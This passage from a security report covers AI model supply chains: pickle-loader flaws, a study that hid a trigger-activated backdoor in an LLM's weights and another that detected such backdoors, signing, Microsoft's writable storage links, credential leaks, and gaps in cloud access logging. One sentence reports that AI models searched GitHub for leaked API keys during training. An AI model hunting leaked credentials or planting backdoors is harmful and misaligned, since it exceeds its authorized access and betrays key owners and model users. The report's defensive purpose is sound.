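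A restricted loader can also have flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a bug in PyTorch's loader that let a specially made checkpoint corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, but a lab running an older version is still exposed even if it uses the restricted loader.

Scanners are the most widely deployed protection, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). They inspect a pickle file without running it and warn about suspicious functions. Hugging Face uses several, but they miss some malicious files and flag some harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless files. They chose files that Hugging Face had either not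 scanned or marked unsafe, so the false alarm rate for ordinary files may be lower.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces what the pickle program would do and checks how it uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and falsely flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. Hugging Face's scanners would not have helped people who downloaded models through the Microsoft link, because those files came straight from Azure.

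### Why a safe format does not detect altered weights

A safetensors file contains only data, so loading it doesn't run hidden code. But the format doesn't verify that the weights are the ones the developer saved. Someone with write permission could replace the file with another valid one containing different weights, and the model could then behave in ways its developer never intended.

The change can be very small. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, altered about 5,600 of a model's 2.8 billion weights, or 0.0002 percent. The altered model produced chosen text when its input contained a trigger. On eight ordinary test prompts, its top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original model's at every position tested. Eight prompts are too few to show that the model behaved the same in normal use, but a quick check after downloading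 might well miss such a change.

Testing a model's behaviour reveals this kind of backdoor only if a test includes the trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for backdoors in the weights instead. A script compared a small model's weights before and after further training and summarized the differences on one page, which a language model then reviewed. The language model flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor and 7 of 320 without one, but it missed all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which change a model by adding small sets of weights to it. Bulut did not test attackers who knew about the method and tried to evade it.

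A replaced file is much easier to detect if the publisher has a trusted record of the original. The publisher computes a hash of the original file, and each user checks that the downloaded copy has the same hash. This check exposes any change to the code or the weights.

The publisher has to keep the hash somewhere an attacker cannot change it. If it is in the same storage account as the model, an intruder with write permission can replace both. In the Microsoft case, the GitHub page would have been a good place for it, because the Azure token gave no access to GitHub. Tanveer also notes that a hash supplied with a malicious model does not show that the model is harmless.

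A digital signature removes the need to store the hashes separately. The publisher signs the hashes of the model's files with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder can delete the signature or replace it with one made with another key, but cannot forge the publisher's. Users therefore need to know the publisher's public key and reject files without a valid signature from that publisher.

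In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any format and size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes adding the same signing standard to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models.

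Checking signatures is less common than making them. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) studied KServe, widely used software for running models on clusters of machines. When KServe downloads a model from object storage, the files are "verified against nothing", so if someone swapped a model in a compromised bucket, KServe would use the replacement. Kliukovkin proposed having KServe check each download against an expected hash or a signature. This need not slow delivery much, since computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, though computing it afterwards added up to 53 percent.

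Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes the templates and settings distributed with a model but not its signed weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack, but the paper reports that developers of openly shared models rarely do this.

Many people also run a compressed copy of a model, which often comes from someone other than the original developer and isn't covered by the developer's signature. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and confirm that the result matched. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of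 eight files exactly. Publishers could therefore fix much of this problem by recording how they made each copy.

### Writable links to Microsoft PC Manager

In 2025 the security company Trend Micro published research from 2023 on a second case, involving Microsoft PC Manager, a program that cleans up and maintains Windows computers. Microsoft was distributing the program through links whose SAS tokens allowed anyone to read, write, delete and list files in the storage container, so an attacker could have replaced the installers with malware.

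Trend Micro found two such links, each to a different storage account, and reported them to Microsoft as ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528. Both tokens were narrower than the one in the AI research case, as each covered a single container and expired in March 2024.

The link described in ZDI-23-1527 was in the public GitHub repository for WinGet, Microsoft's tool for installing Windows software. The link led to a container with 384 gigabytes of data, apparently many releases of PC Manager. Writable tokens had appeared in the repository since at least 4 November 2022, so an attacker could have changed the releases at any time between then and September 2023.

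WinGet compared the downloaded PC Manager installer with the SHA-256 hash in its GitHub entry for the app, a safeguard that the AI models' download script may have lacked. An attacker could not use the SAS token to change that entry, so a replaced installer would have triggered a warning. Trend Micro cautions that some users might have ignored the warning because they trusted the source.

The link in ZDI-23-1528 was behind the download button on PC Manager's official website. The container it pointed to held about 127 gigabytes. People who used the button got the installer directly, without WinGet's hash check. Some versions of PC Manager also updated themselves by default, so Trend Micro thought a malicious file could have reached existing installations as well as new users.

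The publisher's digital signature also helps protect Windows software. Trend Micro found no signing certificates in the storage account, so an attacker could not have used the account to sign a fake installer as Microsoft. The attacker could still have offered an unsigned file, or one signed with a certificate stolen elsewhere, and relied on people's trust in the Microsoft website. Trend Micro does not report that anyone did this.

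The timing raises doubts about how quickly Microsoft applied the lessons of the AI research exposure. In its post of 18 September 2023, Microsoft advised customers to give SAS tokens only the permissions they need. It also said its scanner was now properly reporting all tokens with excessive access in its public repositories. The PC Manager installer in the WinGet entry has the same date in its file name, and the writable token in its link expired exactly 180 days after that date. Someone at Microsoft therefore probably created the token on the day the post came out.

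Trend Micro does not say whether Microsoft's scanner had flagged the link. The link used PC Manager's own domain instead of a standard Azure one, which could have made it harder to recognize. After Trend Micro's report, Microsoft replaced the writable token with a read-only one. It later removed the tokens from the WinGet entries and sent website visitors to its app store instead.

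## How leaked links and keys are found

Wiz and Trend Micro found Microsoft's links in places that anyone could read, including public GitHub repositories. Many other people search the same places, some to warn the owners and some to use what they find.

### Where storage credentials leak

Leaks in code often begin when a developer writes a key into a script to get it working and later publishes the script. Deleting the key in a newer version does not remove it from the repository's history. Notebooks, the files in which researchers mix code with its results, can also leak signed links because they save any link the code prints.

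Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, can hide keys in a similar way. Developers build an image in layers, and a file deleted in one layer is still present in the layer beneath. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, searched image stores and code servers that their owners had left open to the web. It found 80,000 credentials, about 10,000 of which still worked (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Cloud credentials from container images were more likely to work (60 percent) than those from code servers (47 percent), probably because images are closer to the systems a company is running. About 18 percent of the image stores went offline within weeks, but some of the credentials found in them kept working.

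Anyone who installs a mobile app can extract a key stored in its files. An app can also expose data without leaking a key, if its storage doesn't properly restrict access. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to other companies' models. The developer had misconfigured Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), this well-known type of mistake can expose storage buckets as well as databases.

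Signed links are especially likely to leak through logs, because web servers and network equipment often record full addresses. A program that uses an Azure account key sends only a signature made with the key, so the key does not appear in those logs.

Private repositories and workplace tools also hold many credentials. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of the internal code repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. Of its customers' incidents, 28 percent occurred entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. A break-in exposes these credentials to outsiders. In October 2025, a criminal group copied 28,000 repositories from a code server used by Red Hat's consulting business. The stolen files included customers' keys and passwords, and the breach affected about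 800 organizations.

### How searchers find them

The simplest method is to search public code for text with a known form. Permanent AWS access keys, for example, have an identifier that starts with AKIA. A program can check each new commit (a saved set of changes) as soon as it appears on GitHub. GitGuardian does this for all public commits and sent commit authors 2.5 million warning emails in 2025. Attackers can run the same search, and so can AI models. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its models had searched GitHub for leaked keys during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

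Searchers can also look for buckets whose owners allow anonymous access. They don't need a credential for these, but they still need the bucket's name. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible S3 names at roughly 10¹⁰¹, too many to try one by one. Searchers therefore guess names by combining likely words, such as a company's name and "production". They can also collect names from records of DNS lookups, the requests computers make to turn a web address into a numerical one.

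Izhikevich and colleagues describe how academic researchers have obtained bucket names. Continella and colleagues found them in DNS records, and Cable and colleagues trained a machine learning model to generate more. In a survey of almost 200,000 buckets, 10 percent contained sensitive data, including passports and financial records.

Searchers no longer have to find open buckets themselves, because some companies run searchable indexes of them. Cyble, a security company, searched one index, ODIN, for credentials in the settings files that programs read when they start, and got 110,000 results. Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, counted 124,967 files in open buckets that had "credentials" in the file name, though some of these may be blank templates or examples.

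The total number of exposed files is uncertain. Security Affairs reports 19.6 billion in *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required*, while Cyble reports 200 billion. Either total would include files that owners meant to publish, such as images for websites. Security Affairs also describes how one exposed file can lead to others. A settings file might contain a database password, and the database might contain customers' logins. The workstation backups in the Microsoft case posed the same kind of risk.

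### How many credentials leak

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Its count includes passwords, private keys and keys to online services. The company recognizes some secrets by their fixed format and uses machine learning to classify the rest. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 with its latest false-positive filter, so the yearly figures are comparable.

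Public commits grew by 43 percent over the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent. The increase in secrets therefore does not mean that developers have become more careless. GitHub blocks some secrets, which may have contributed to the lower rate.

In August 2025, commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, leaked 31 secrets per thousand, about 2.4 times the rate for commits written by people alone. By December, the Claude Code rate had fallen to 13 per thousand, about the same as for people alone.

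Only some of these secrets open cloud storage. GitGuardian's *Azure SAS URL* lists 142.5 occurrences of signed links per million commits. If that rate held for all 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, they would contain about 276,000 of these links. This is a rough estimate, and many of the links may be copies, have expired, or give access only to files meant for the public.

It is harder to say how often AI developers leak their own credentials. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81 percent, but these are keys for using services such as OpenAI's or DeepSeek's, and most of them probably belong to customers. A stranger can use such a key to run up the customer's bill, but not to open the storage where the AI company keeps its checkpoints.

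All these counts miss credentials that leaked where the scanner could not search, such as a private chat or a criminal forum. They also include credentials that no longer work or that nobody has misused. GitGuardian validates some types of secret before counting them but accepts others on their format alone. Even a working key may give access to very little.

Many leaked credentials keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked, down from nearly 70 percent a year earlier. According to GitGuardian, teams put off replacing a key because doing so can break every program that uses it. Replacing an Azure account key can cause the same problem.

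### What happens to planted files and keys

In February 2022, Izhikevich and colleagues set up 112 decoy S3 buckets to learn who looks for open storage and what they do with it. Anyone could read the buckets and add files to them, and the researchers watched them for six months. Each bucket held fake client records, email archives and a private key, among other files.

| Event | Time after the buckets opened |
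|---|---|
| Someone lists the contents of a bucket | 40 minutes |
| Someone uploads a file | 10 days |
| Someone downloads a file | 27 days |
| Someone tries to delete one of the planted files | 134 days |

The first file a visitor uploaded contained instructions for making the bucket private. Other visitors put malicious files in 16 of the buckets, including code that would have given an attacker control of a computer that ran it.

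Buckets named after companies drew visits from an average of 195 internet addresses each. Buckets with random 16-character names drew an average of six when the team had posted the name on sites such as GitHub and Twitter, and about one when it hadn't. A random name therefore gives some protection against guessing, but it is no substitute for making the bucket private, because every link to a file in the bucket reveals the name.

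A second experiment, in October 2022, tested whether people would use credentials they found. The team created 120 buckets named after 60 large American companies and left a document in each with a username and password for a decoy server. Most visitors to the buckets never tried to log in, but eight people or groups who had downloaded the document made more than 3,000 attempts over the following month.

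Buckets named after technology companies attracted the most attention, from an average of 28 addresses each. The two named after NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, drew 44 each. AI developers may well attract more searchers now than in 2022. After nine days, Amazon warned the team that two of the 120 decoy buckets were exposing sensitive data.

*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarizes a more recent test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Outsiders later visited some of the addresses and used AWS credentials from the prompts. Dragos reported evidence that attackers had broken into some providers, and that some companies running models for online marketplaces had read customers' prompts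 without permission. An engineer who pastes a script containing a storage key into an AI service could therefore leak the key without publishing it.

These tests show that some strangers use what they find, but they don't establish how likely a particular leaked key is to be used. In real attacks, extortionists known as Codefinger used leaked AWS keys to lock owners out of their S3 data.

### How secret scanning works

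GitHub scans all public repositories for secrets at no charge. It compares the code with a list of patterns and alerts the repository's owner when it finds a match. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* explains that GitHub also reports some secrets directly to the issuer, if the issuer has joined its partner programme. This helps when the owner ignores the alert, because the issuer may be able to cancel the key or contact the customer.

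Such alerts come after the secret is public, when a searcher may already have copied it. With push protection, GitHub checks a commit as the developer uploads it and refuses it if it contains a recognized secret. The developer can override the block, in which case GitHub alerts the owner. According to *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*, GitHub expanded the feature in March 2026 to block 39 more types of secret by default. Push protection doesn't catch secrets already in a repository's history, so teams also need ordinary scanning.

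GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* lists the coverage for Enterprise Server 3.17, the edition that companies run on their own machines. Coverage on GitHub's public site may differ. For credentials that open cloud storage, the list gives:

| Credential | Alert after upload | Blocked at upload |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud service account key | Yes | Yes |
| Azure storage account key | Yes | Yes, for recent key formats |
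| Azure SAS token | Yes | No |

So a developer who tries to upload an account key would normally be stopped, but uploading a SAS token signed with that key would only cause an alert afterwards, even though the token can give almost as much access. The list has no entry for signed links to Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, but these are less of a concern because they rarely last more than a week.

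Microsoft's code hosting service, Azure DevOps, had a similar gap in December 2025. Microsoft's *Secret scanning patterns* shows that the service blocked storage account keys at upload and detected SAS tokens for several Azure products, but the list had no entry for Azure Storage SAS tokens.

### Why a signed link is hard to judge

A scanner can recognize many keys by a fixed prefix or a checksum. A checksum is a few characters calculated from the rest of the key, which a program can use to rule out random text. SAS tokens have no fixed prefix, according to GitGuardian, so a scanner has to look for an Azure address, the usual fields and a signature together. Both GitGuardian and GitHub do this.

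Deciding whether the link is a problem is harder. An account key in public code is almost always a mistake, but people often publish signed links on purpose so that others can download a file. The scanner has to read the link's permissions, scope and expiry date to tell whether it is dangerous, and even then the link doesn't show what else is in the storage account. Microsoft's scanner did find the link to its AI research data, but the finding was marked as a false positive.

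A link can stop working before its expiry date if the owner replaces the signing key, so a scanner can confirm that a link still works only by sending a request to Azure. GitGuardian offers this check for SAS links, but GitHub Enterprise Server 3.17 checks the validity of only GitHub's own tokens.

This uncertainty probably explains why GitHub does not block SAS tokens at upload. GitHub limits push protection to token formats it can identify with confidence, because a false match interrupts a developer's work. Blocking might not have prevented the Microsoft exposure, since the researchers meant to publish a link and could easily have overridden the warning. A warning that stated the token's permissions and scope would have been more useful.

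### The exposure at 302.ai

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' AI models, had left 17.6 million files open in Azure storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that most of the 22.72 TB was images, videos and audio, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with users' home addresses and dates of birth. There were also documents about developing language models, which customers may have uploaded for analysis.

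The AI aggregator's files were probably exposed through anonymous access rather than a leaked link or key. Tech Times UK calls the storage "publicly accessible", and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, calls it open and unprotected. Neither mentions a credential. Cybernews thought the exposure was likely accidental but could not be certain how it happened. If anonymous access was the cause, the owner would have had to turn it off to fix the problem. Scanning code for secrets would not have caught it, and replacing the account keys would not have fixed it.

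The data went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the files, but an outside researcher usually cannot see the owner's access logs, if any exist.

302.ai passes requests to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the exposure did not involve those models' developers or their checkpoints. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026) reported that in July 2026 search engines were showing conversations with Anthropic's Claude, some of which contained working material such as API keys. Users had made those conversations public by creating links to share them, so this was not a leak from Anthropic's storage.

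## What the clouds record about object access

An owner who finds a leaked link or key has to work out whether anyone used it. That requires a record of individual reads and writes, which none of the three large clouds keeps unless the customer has asked for it in advance. By default, they mostly record configuration changes.

AWS divides these records into management events and data events. A management event is an action on the configuration of a cloud resource, such as creating a bucket or changing who may open it. A data event is an action on the stored objects, such as reading or overwriting a checkpoint. Google and Microsoft make a similar distinction under other names. Someone who copies a model with a valid key or signed link changes no configuration, so the theft may consist entirely of data events.

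### AWS

According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records management events by default, including the creation or deletion of a bucket and changes to its access policy. Customers can view the last 90 days of these events for free. CloudTrail does not record data events by default, and the free event history never includes them.

To log data events, a customer sets up a trail, which delivers log files to a bucket, and specifies which resources to cover. AWS's *Logging data events* explains how to limit the trail to one bucket, to objects whose names share a prefix, or to reads or writes alone. A trail that logs only writes would record someone replacing a checkpoint but not someone stealing it. If the trail covers only one bucket, a researcher who copies a checkpoint into a new bucket may unknowingly leave access to the copy unlogged.

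Each log entry gives the request, the IP address it came from, who made it and when, according to AWS's *Logging and monitoring in Amazon S3*. For a signed link, the entry can only identify the user or program that signed it, because the link carries no other identity. If a researcher's link leaks, a stranger's downloads would appear under the researcher's name, and the IP address may be the only sign that someone else was involved.

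S3 also has an older system, server access logs. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* compares the two and recommends CloudTrail.

| | CloudTrail data events | Server access logs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A charge per event, plus storage of the logs | Storage of the logs only, if they go to a bucket |
| Delivery | Every 5 minutes | Within a few hours |
| Can cover part of a bucket | Yes | No |
| Object size and transfer time | No | Yes |
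| Requests with invalid credentials | No | Yes |
| Way to check that nobody has altered a log file | Yes | No |

The main weakness of server access logs is that AWS does not promise to deliver every entry. AWS rarely loses one, but its *Logging requests with server access logging* describes the logs as "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". A few missing entries would not hide the download of a large model in thousands of pieces, but a thief can read a small file of passwords with a single request, so the lack of a log entry would not prove that nobody had read the file.

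### Google Cloud

Google Cloud sorts its records into Admin Activity logs and Data Access logs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* says that Admin Activity logs are always on and that customers cannot disable them. They cover actions such as creating buckets and changing permissions. Data Access logs, which cover reading and writing objects, are off until the customer enables them. (The exception is BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, where they are on by default.)

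Google and AWS classify configuration reads differently. Google counts them as data access, so by default an intruder can list a project's buckets and check who has permission to use them without leaving a log entry. AWS treats all operations on S3's configuration as management events.

Google writes an Admin Activity entry whenever someone changes an existing object's access list, but not when someone sets the list during upload. An employee who uploads a file as public therefore leaves no log entry unless Data Access logs are on.

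When a customer turns on Data Access logs for Cloud Storage, the logs cover every bucket in the project. A lab that wants to log access only to its checkpoints would have to put them in their own project or use a separate feature, usage logs, which it sets up for each bucket. A Data Access log entry normally gives the time, the operation, the bucket or object, the account that made the request and the IP address it came from.

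Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* describes a usage log as a spreadsheet-style file with one line per request, giving the IP address, the object, the number of bytes sent and the software that made the request. It has no field for the requester's identity. Google recommends audit logs in most cases, but the byte count in a usage log helps an investigator distinguish a partial read of a file from a full download.

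Usage logs also include the full web address of each request. Unless Google removes the signature before writing the log, anyone who can read the log could copy a working signed link from it.

### Azure

Azure records more about storage traffic by default than AWS or Google, but only as totals. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists metrics that Azure collects automatically for every storage account, including the number of requests and the amount of data leaving the account each minute. An owner can break these down by type of operation and by how the requester gained access. The access categories include account keys, SAS tokens, user delegation SAS tokens, Entra ID sign-ins and anonymous requests.

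The metrics could help an owner who has never turned on logging. 302.ai's 17.6 million open files were in Azure storage and were probably open to anonymous access. If so, the metrics would have counted the anonymous requests, but would not have shown which files people opened or where the requests came from.

To log object access in Azure Blob Storage, the customer has to create a diagnostic setting, which specifies which categories of logs to collect (reads, writes or deletions) and where to send them. The table shows part of a log entry that the invented link to examplelab's checkpoint might produce, with invented values.

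| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| time | 3 December 2026, 02:14:09 | When the request arrived |
| operationName | GetBlob | The requester read a file |
| callerIpAddress | 203.0.113.15:50112 | Internet address and port |
| objectKey | /examplelab/checkpoints/step-40000.ckpt | The file |
| identity type | SAS Key | The requester used a SAS token |
| tokenHash | key1(9F2C...), SasSignature(04D6...) | Which account key signed the token, with a hash of the key and a hash of the token |
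| downloadRange | bytes=0-7999999 | The part of the file requested |
| responseBodySize | 8000000 | Bytes sent |

Programs usually download large files in pieces, and the byte range shows which piece each request fetched. An investigator can put the ranges together to tell whether someone copied a whole checkpoint or stopped partway. This matters because half of a model's weights would be much less useful to a thief than all of them.

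### What it costs to log reads

AWS says it leaves data events off because they are often numerous and cost extra. Google appears to have the same concern, since its documentation explains how to exclude Data Access logs that push a project over its free allowance.

AWS charges only $0.10 for every 100,000 data events delivered to a bucket. A second copy of management events costs 20 times as much, at $2 per 100,000. AWS can give away the first copy because customers change their configuration far less often than they read their files.

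File size determines whether the number of events is a good reason to leave logging off. Suppose a program reads the 2 TB of weights from a trillion-weight model in 8 MB pieces, and each piece counts as one event. Logging the resulting 250,000 events costs 25 cents. The table applies the same assumption to other work described earlier, except that it counts one request per file for the training data.

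| Activity | Data events | CloudTrail charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 2 TB of weights once | 250,000 | $0.25 |
| Saving one full 14 TB checkpoint | 1.75 million | $1.75 |
| Saving 155 such checkpoints in a day | 271 million | $271 |
| Running 3,589 evaluations that each read 2.6 TB | 1.17 billion | $1,166 |
| Reading a billion small training files once | 1 billion | $1,000 |

The two middle figures, for checkpoints and evaluations, are deliberately high. The rate of 155 checkpoints a day comes from MLCommons' rule of thumb for a cluster the size of Meta's, and a training system would probably keep many of those on local machines. The evaluation figure assumes that every evaluation ByteDance ran in 30 days read as much as its largest reported one. ByteDance doesn't use S3 for this, so the price is only for comparison. Even with this high estimate, logging a month of evaluations would cost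 about as much as logging one pass over the training files.

AWS's reason is somewhat persuasive for training data. Logging a run that reads a billion separate files five times would cost $5,000, and any unusual request would be hard to find among five billion ordinary ones. A lab could avoid most of this by packing the files into larger archives. With a thousand files in each archive and one request per archive, logging a single pass would cost $1.

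Cost is a weak reason not to log access to checkpoints. Logging a day of saves costs $271, while Microsoft estimates that lost training time can cost up to millions of dollars a day. CloudTrail can also log a single bucket, so a lab can record who reads its models without paying to log access to its training data.

Storing the logs adds a small cost. If each entry takes up about a kilobyte, a billion entries fill a terabyte before compression. CloudTrail Lake, a service for storing and searching these logs, charges $0.023 per gigabyte per month after the first year, or about $23 a month for a terabyte. Compressed logs need less space; AWS says they typically expand to five to ten times their size when unpacked.

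Taking logs into Lake costs more, at $0.75 per gigabyte. CloudKeeper's guide to AWS services lists Lake as closed to new customers as of 31 May 2026, although AWS's price list still describes a free trial for them. An ordinary bucket also stores the log files.

AWS also sells a cheaper way to watch for unusual activity. For another $0.03 per 100,000 events, CloudTrail condenses them into five-minute summaries of how often people used the data and which operations they performed. A summary could alert a team to a burst of reads, but the team would need the full entries to see which files were read.

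### Requests that the logs leave out

The largest gap in object logging is in Google Cloud, where audit logs do not track access to public objects. If someone accidentally makes a checkpoint public, strangers can download it without producing an audit log entry, even with Data Access logs on. Google's usage logs do record these downloads, so customers need both kinds of log to cover that mistake. CloudTrail includes anonymous requests once data events are on, and Azure's logs mark them as anonymous.

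Google also removes some details from the entries it does write. When a signed-in user downloads a file through a web browser, outside Google's own console, the Data Access entry omits the user's email and IP addresses. The owner can see that a download took place but not who made it. A usage log would record the IP address.

On AWS, the missing entries are mostly for failed requests. CloudTrail records a request whose credentials are valid but lack the necessary permission. It doesn't record a request with invalid credentials, although server access logs do. If someone found a signed S3 link and changed the file name to try to reach another checkpoint, the request would fail the signature check. An owner who relied on CloudTrail alone would miss this early sign that the link had leaked.

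Neither AWS logging system records requests that a VPC endpoint policy blocks. A VPC endpoint is a private route from a customer's own cloud network to S3, and its policy limits what can pass through. If a program inside a lab's network tried to send data to an outsider's bucket and the policy blocked it, neither log would show the attempt. That matters less than a missing record of a successful theft, but the lab would lose a warning that something inside its network was misbehaving.

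### Requests from another AWS account

Labs often share buckets with partners who have their own AWS accounts. To explain who receives the log in such cases, AWS gives an example in which account A owns the bucket, account B requests an object, and account C owns that object, perhaps because C uploaded it. CloudTrail delivers the log entry to both B and A, even if A has no permission to read the object.

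This assumes that each account has set up its own logging. If a lab owns the bucket but has not turned on data events, a partner that logs its own requests will have a record of its reads, but the lab will not. If the requester is a thief, the thief's account can receive a full copy of the log entries, while the lab still has none.

AWS mentions no delivery to account C. A contractor that trains a model and saves the checkpoints in its client's bucket might therefore own the files but depend on the client to find out who has read them.

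The bucket owner's copy can also lack details. AWS redacts or omits some entries for requests it refused. If B uses an email address to give someone access to an object, the owner's entry shows that B changed the object's access list but leaves out the address and the permission granted. The owner would have to inspect the object itself to find out who had gained access.

### Mitiga's finding about Google's logs

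A log that includes every request can still be too vague to use. In early 2023, Mitiga, a company that investigates break-ins to cloud systems, examined what traces an attacker would leave after stealing data from Google Cloud. Marinov (2023), in *Security Advisory*, reported that Google logged reading a file, downloading it, copying it to someone else's storage and viewing its metadata (such as its creation time) as the same "get" event.

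In the attack she described, the intruder first takes over one of the victim's accounts and gives it permission to write to a bucket the intruder owns. The intruder then uses the account to copy the files into that bucket. She argued that an investigator could not pick out the copies, because an organization's programs may read files thousands or millions of times in ordinary work. Mitiga could only suggest looking for reads at odd hours, from unfamiliar addresses, by unexpected accounts or in unusual numbers.

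Google told Mitiga that it did not consider the gap a vulnerability, but accepted that its logging could be better for investigating thefts between organizations. On 1 March 2023 a Google spokesperson told Help Net Security, for its article *Google Cloud Platform allows data exfiltration without a (forensic) trace*, that there was "no exfiltration risk", that customers had not raised the issue, and that Google was examining the gap.

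Google is right that the logs gave the attacker no new access, since the attack needs a stolen account with permission to read the files. But Mitiga's complaint was that the victim could not work out afterwards what the attacker had taken, and Google conceded this in its statement.

Marinov's own AWS samples list viewing metadata, downloading and reading under one event, GetObject, and only copying has its own name. This suggests a smaller difference than she described when she presented AWS as a better example, with a separate event name for each action. No storage service can really separate reading from downloading, because in both cases it sends the file to the requester and cannot observe what happens next.

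Google has since closed the most important part of the gap. According to its current documentation, when someone copies an object to another bucket, the log entry for the read includes a destination field naming that bucket. Investigators can search this field for buckets outside the company, the pattern Mitiga said was invisible. A copy also produces two entries, one for the read and one for the write.

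Google still puts reads of an object's contents and reads of its metadata in the same logging category, so a customer who turns on logging for one also gets the other. There is also no destination to log when a thief downloads files to a machine outside Google instead of copying them to another bucket. In that case, the byte counts in the usage logs would be better evidence of how much the thief took, if the customer had turned those logs on.

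### Tracing the use of a signed link

Azure's logs include a hash of the SAS token, which an investigator can use to trace a leaked link. The hash appears in the log entries for the file the link points to. The same token always produces the same hash, so the investigator can then collect every request made with that token, across all the files it opened. The hash cannot be turned back into the token, so someone who reads the log cannot use the hash to get into the account.

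The hash identifies a token, not a person. If ten people use the same link, their requests all have the same hash and can be told apart only by IP address and software. A thief can hide their IP address by renting a cloud machine or using a privacy service. A log entry for an account SAS also does not show who created the token.

A lab can reduce this problem by making a separate link for each recipient. Tokens with different terms have different signatures and therefore different hashes, so the lab can tell whose token leaked, but it has to keep its own list of which token it sent to which partner.

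Google Cloud does this more directly. When creating a signed link, a customer can add up to four labels, such as a recipient's name or the number of an approved request, and Google copies them into the audit log whenever someone uses the link. If a link labelled with one partner's name turned up in requests from an unknown network, the lab would know which partner to call. The customer must add the labels before signing the link, and they have no effect unless Data Access logs are on.

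### How quickly records arrive and how long they last

Google's audit logs arrive within seconds and CloudTrail's data events every five minutes, so an automatic alarm could in principle interrupt a thief during the 27 minutes it takes to copy a trillion-weight model at 10 gigabits per second. Google's usage logs and S3's server access logs are useful mainly for investigating afterwards, because Google creates its usage logs once an hour, typically 15 minutes after the hour ends, and S3's logs take up to a few hours.

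How far back an investigation can go depends on how long the customer keeps the logs. The 90 days of free history on AWS cover only management events. Customers can keep CloudTrail files in their own bucket indefinitely or set rules that delete them after a certain time. CloudTrail Lake can hold events for up to ten years. Google suggests copying audit logs to a storage bucket or BigQuery to keep them longer, and Azure customers can send theirs to a storage account.

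Short log retention works for investigating attacks that the owner notices quickly, such as file deletion. But a leaked link can be public for years before anyone reports it and the owner checks the logs. By then, the earliest entries, which may include the first theft, could be gone.

### What records could have shown in the Microsoft case

The exposure of Microsoft's AI research data shows how much difference the records make. Microsoft has not said which records it had, so the following analysis is an inference from the published dates and Azure's current documentation.

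Without any logs or metrics, the investigator could still use GitHub's history to find when the link went public and when someone replaced it, and the link itself would show what its token allowed. The investigator could also list the files in the account and check when each was last modified. A modification date long after a model file's upload would suggest that someone had replaced the file, and comparing it with an older copy would show whether they had. But reading a file doesn't change it, so the investigator could not tell whether one stranger had copied the employees' backups, or a hundred, or none, and could truthfully report finding no evidence of access in any of these cases.

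The investigator could use Azure's default metrics to look for a large theft. Someone copying the full 38 TB over a 10-gigabit connection would have pulled about 75 gigabytes a minute for hours, and the metrics would have counted all of it under SAS tokens. If a model file was about 100 megabytes, ordinary users would have had to download it 380,000 times to move as much data. That jump would be hard to miss unless Microsoft's own programs were also using SAS tokens to move large amounts of data within Azure, which the metric also counts.

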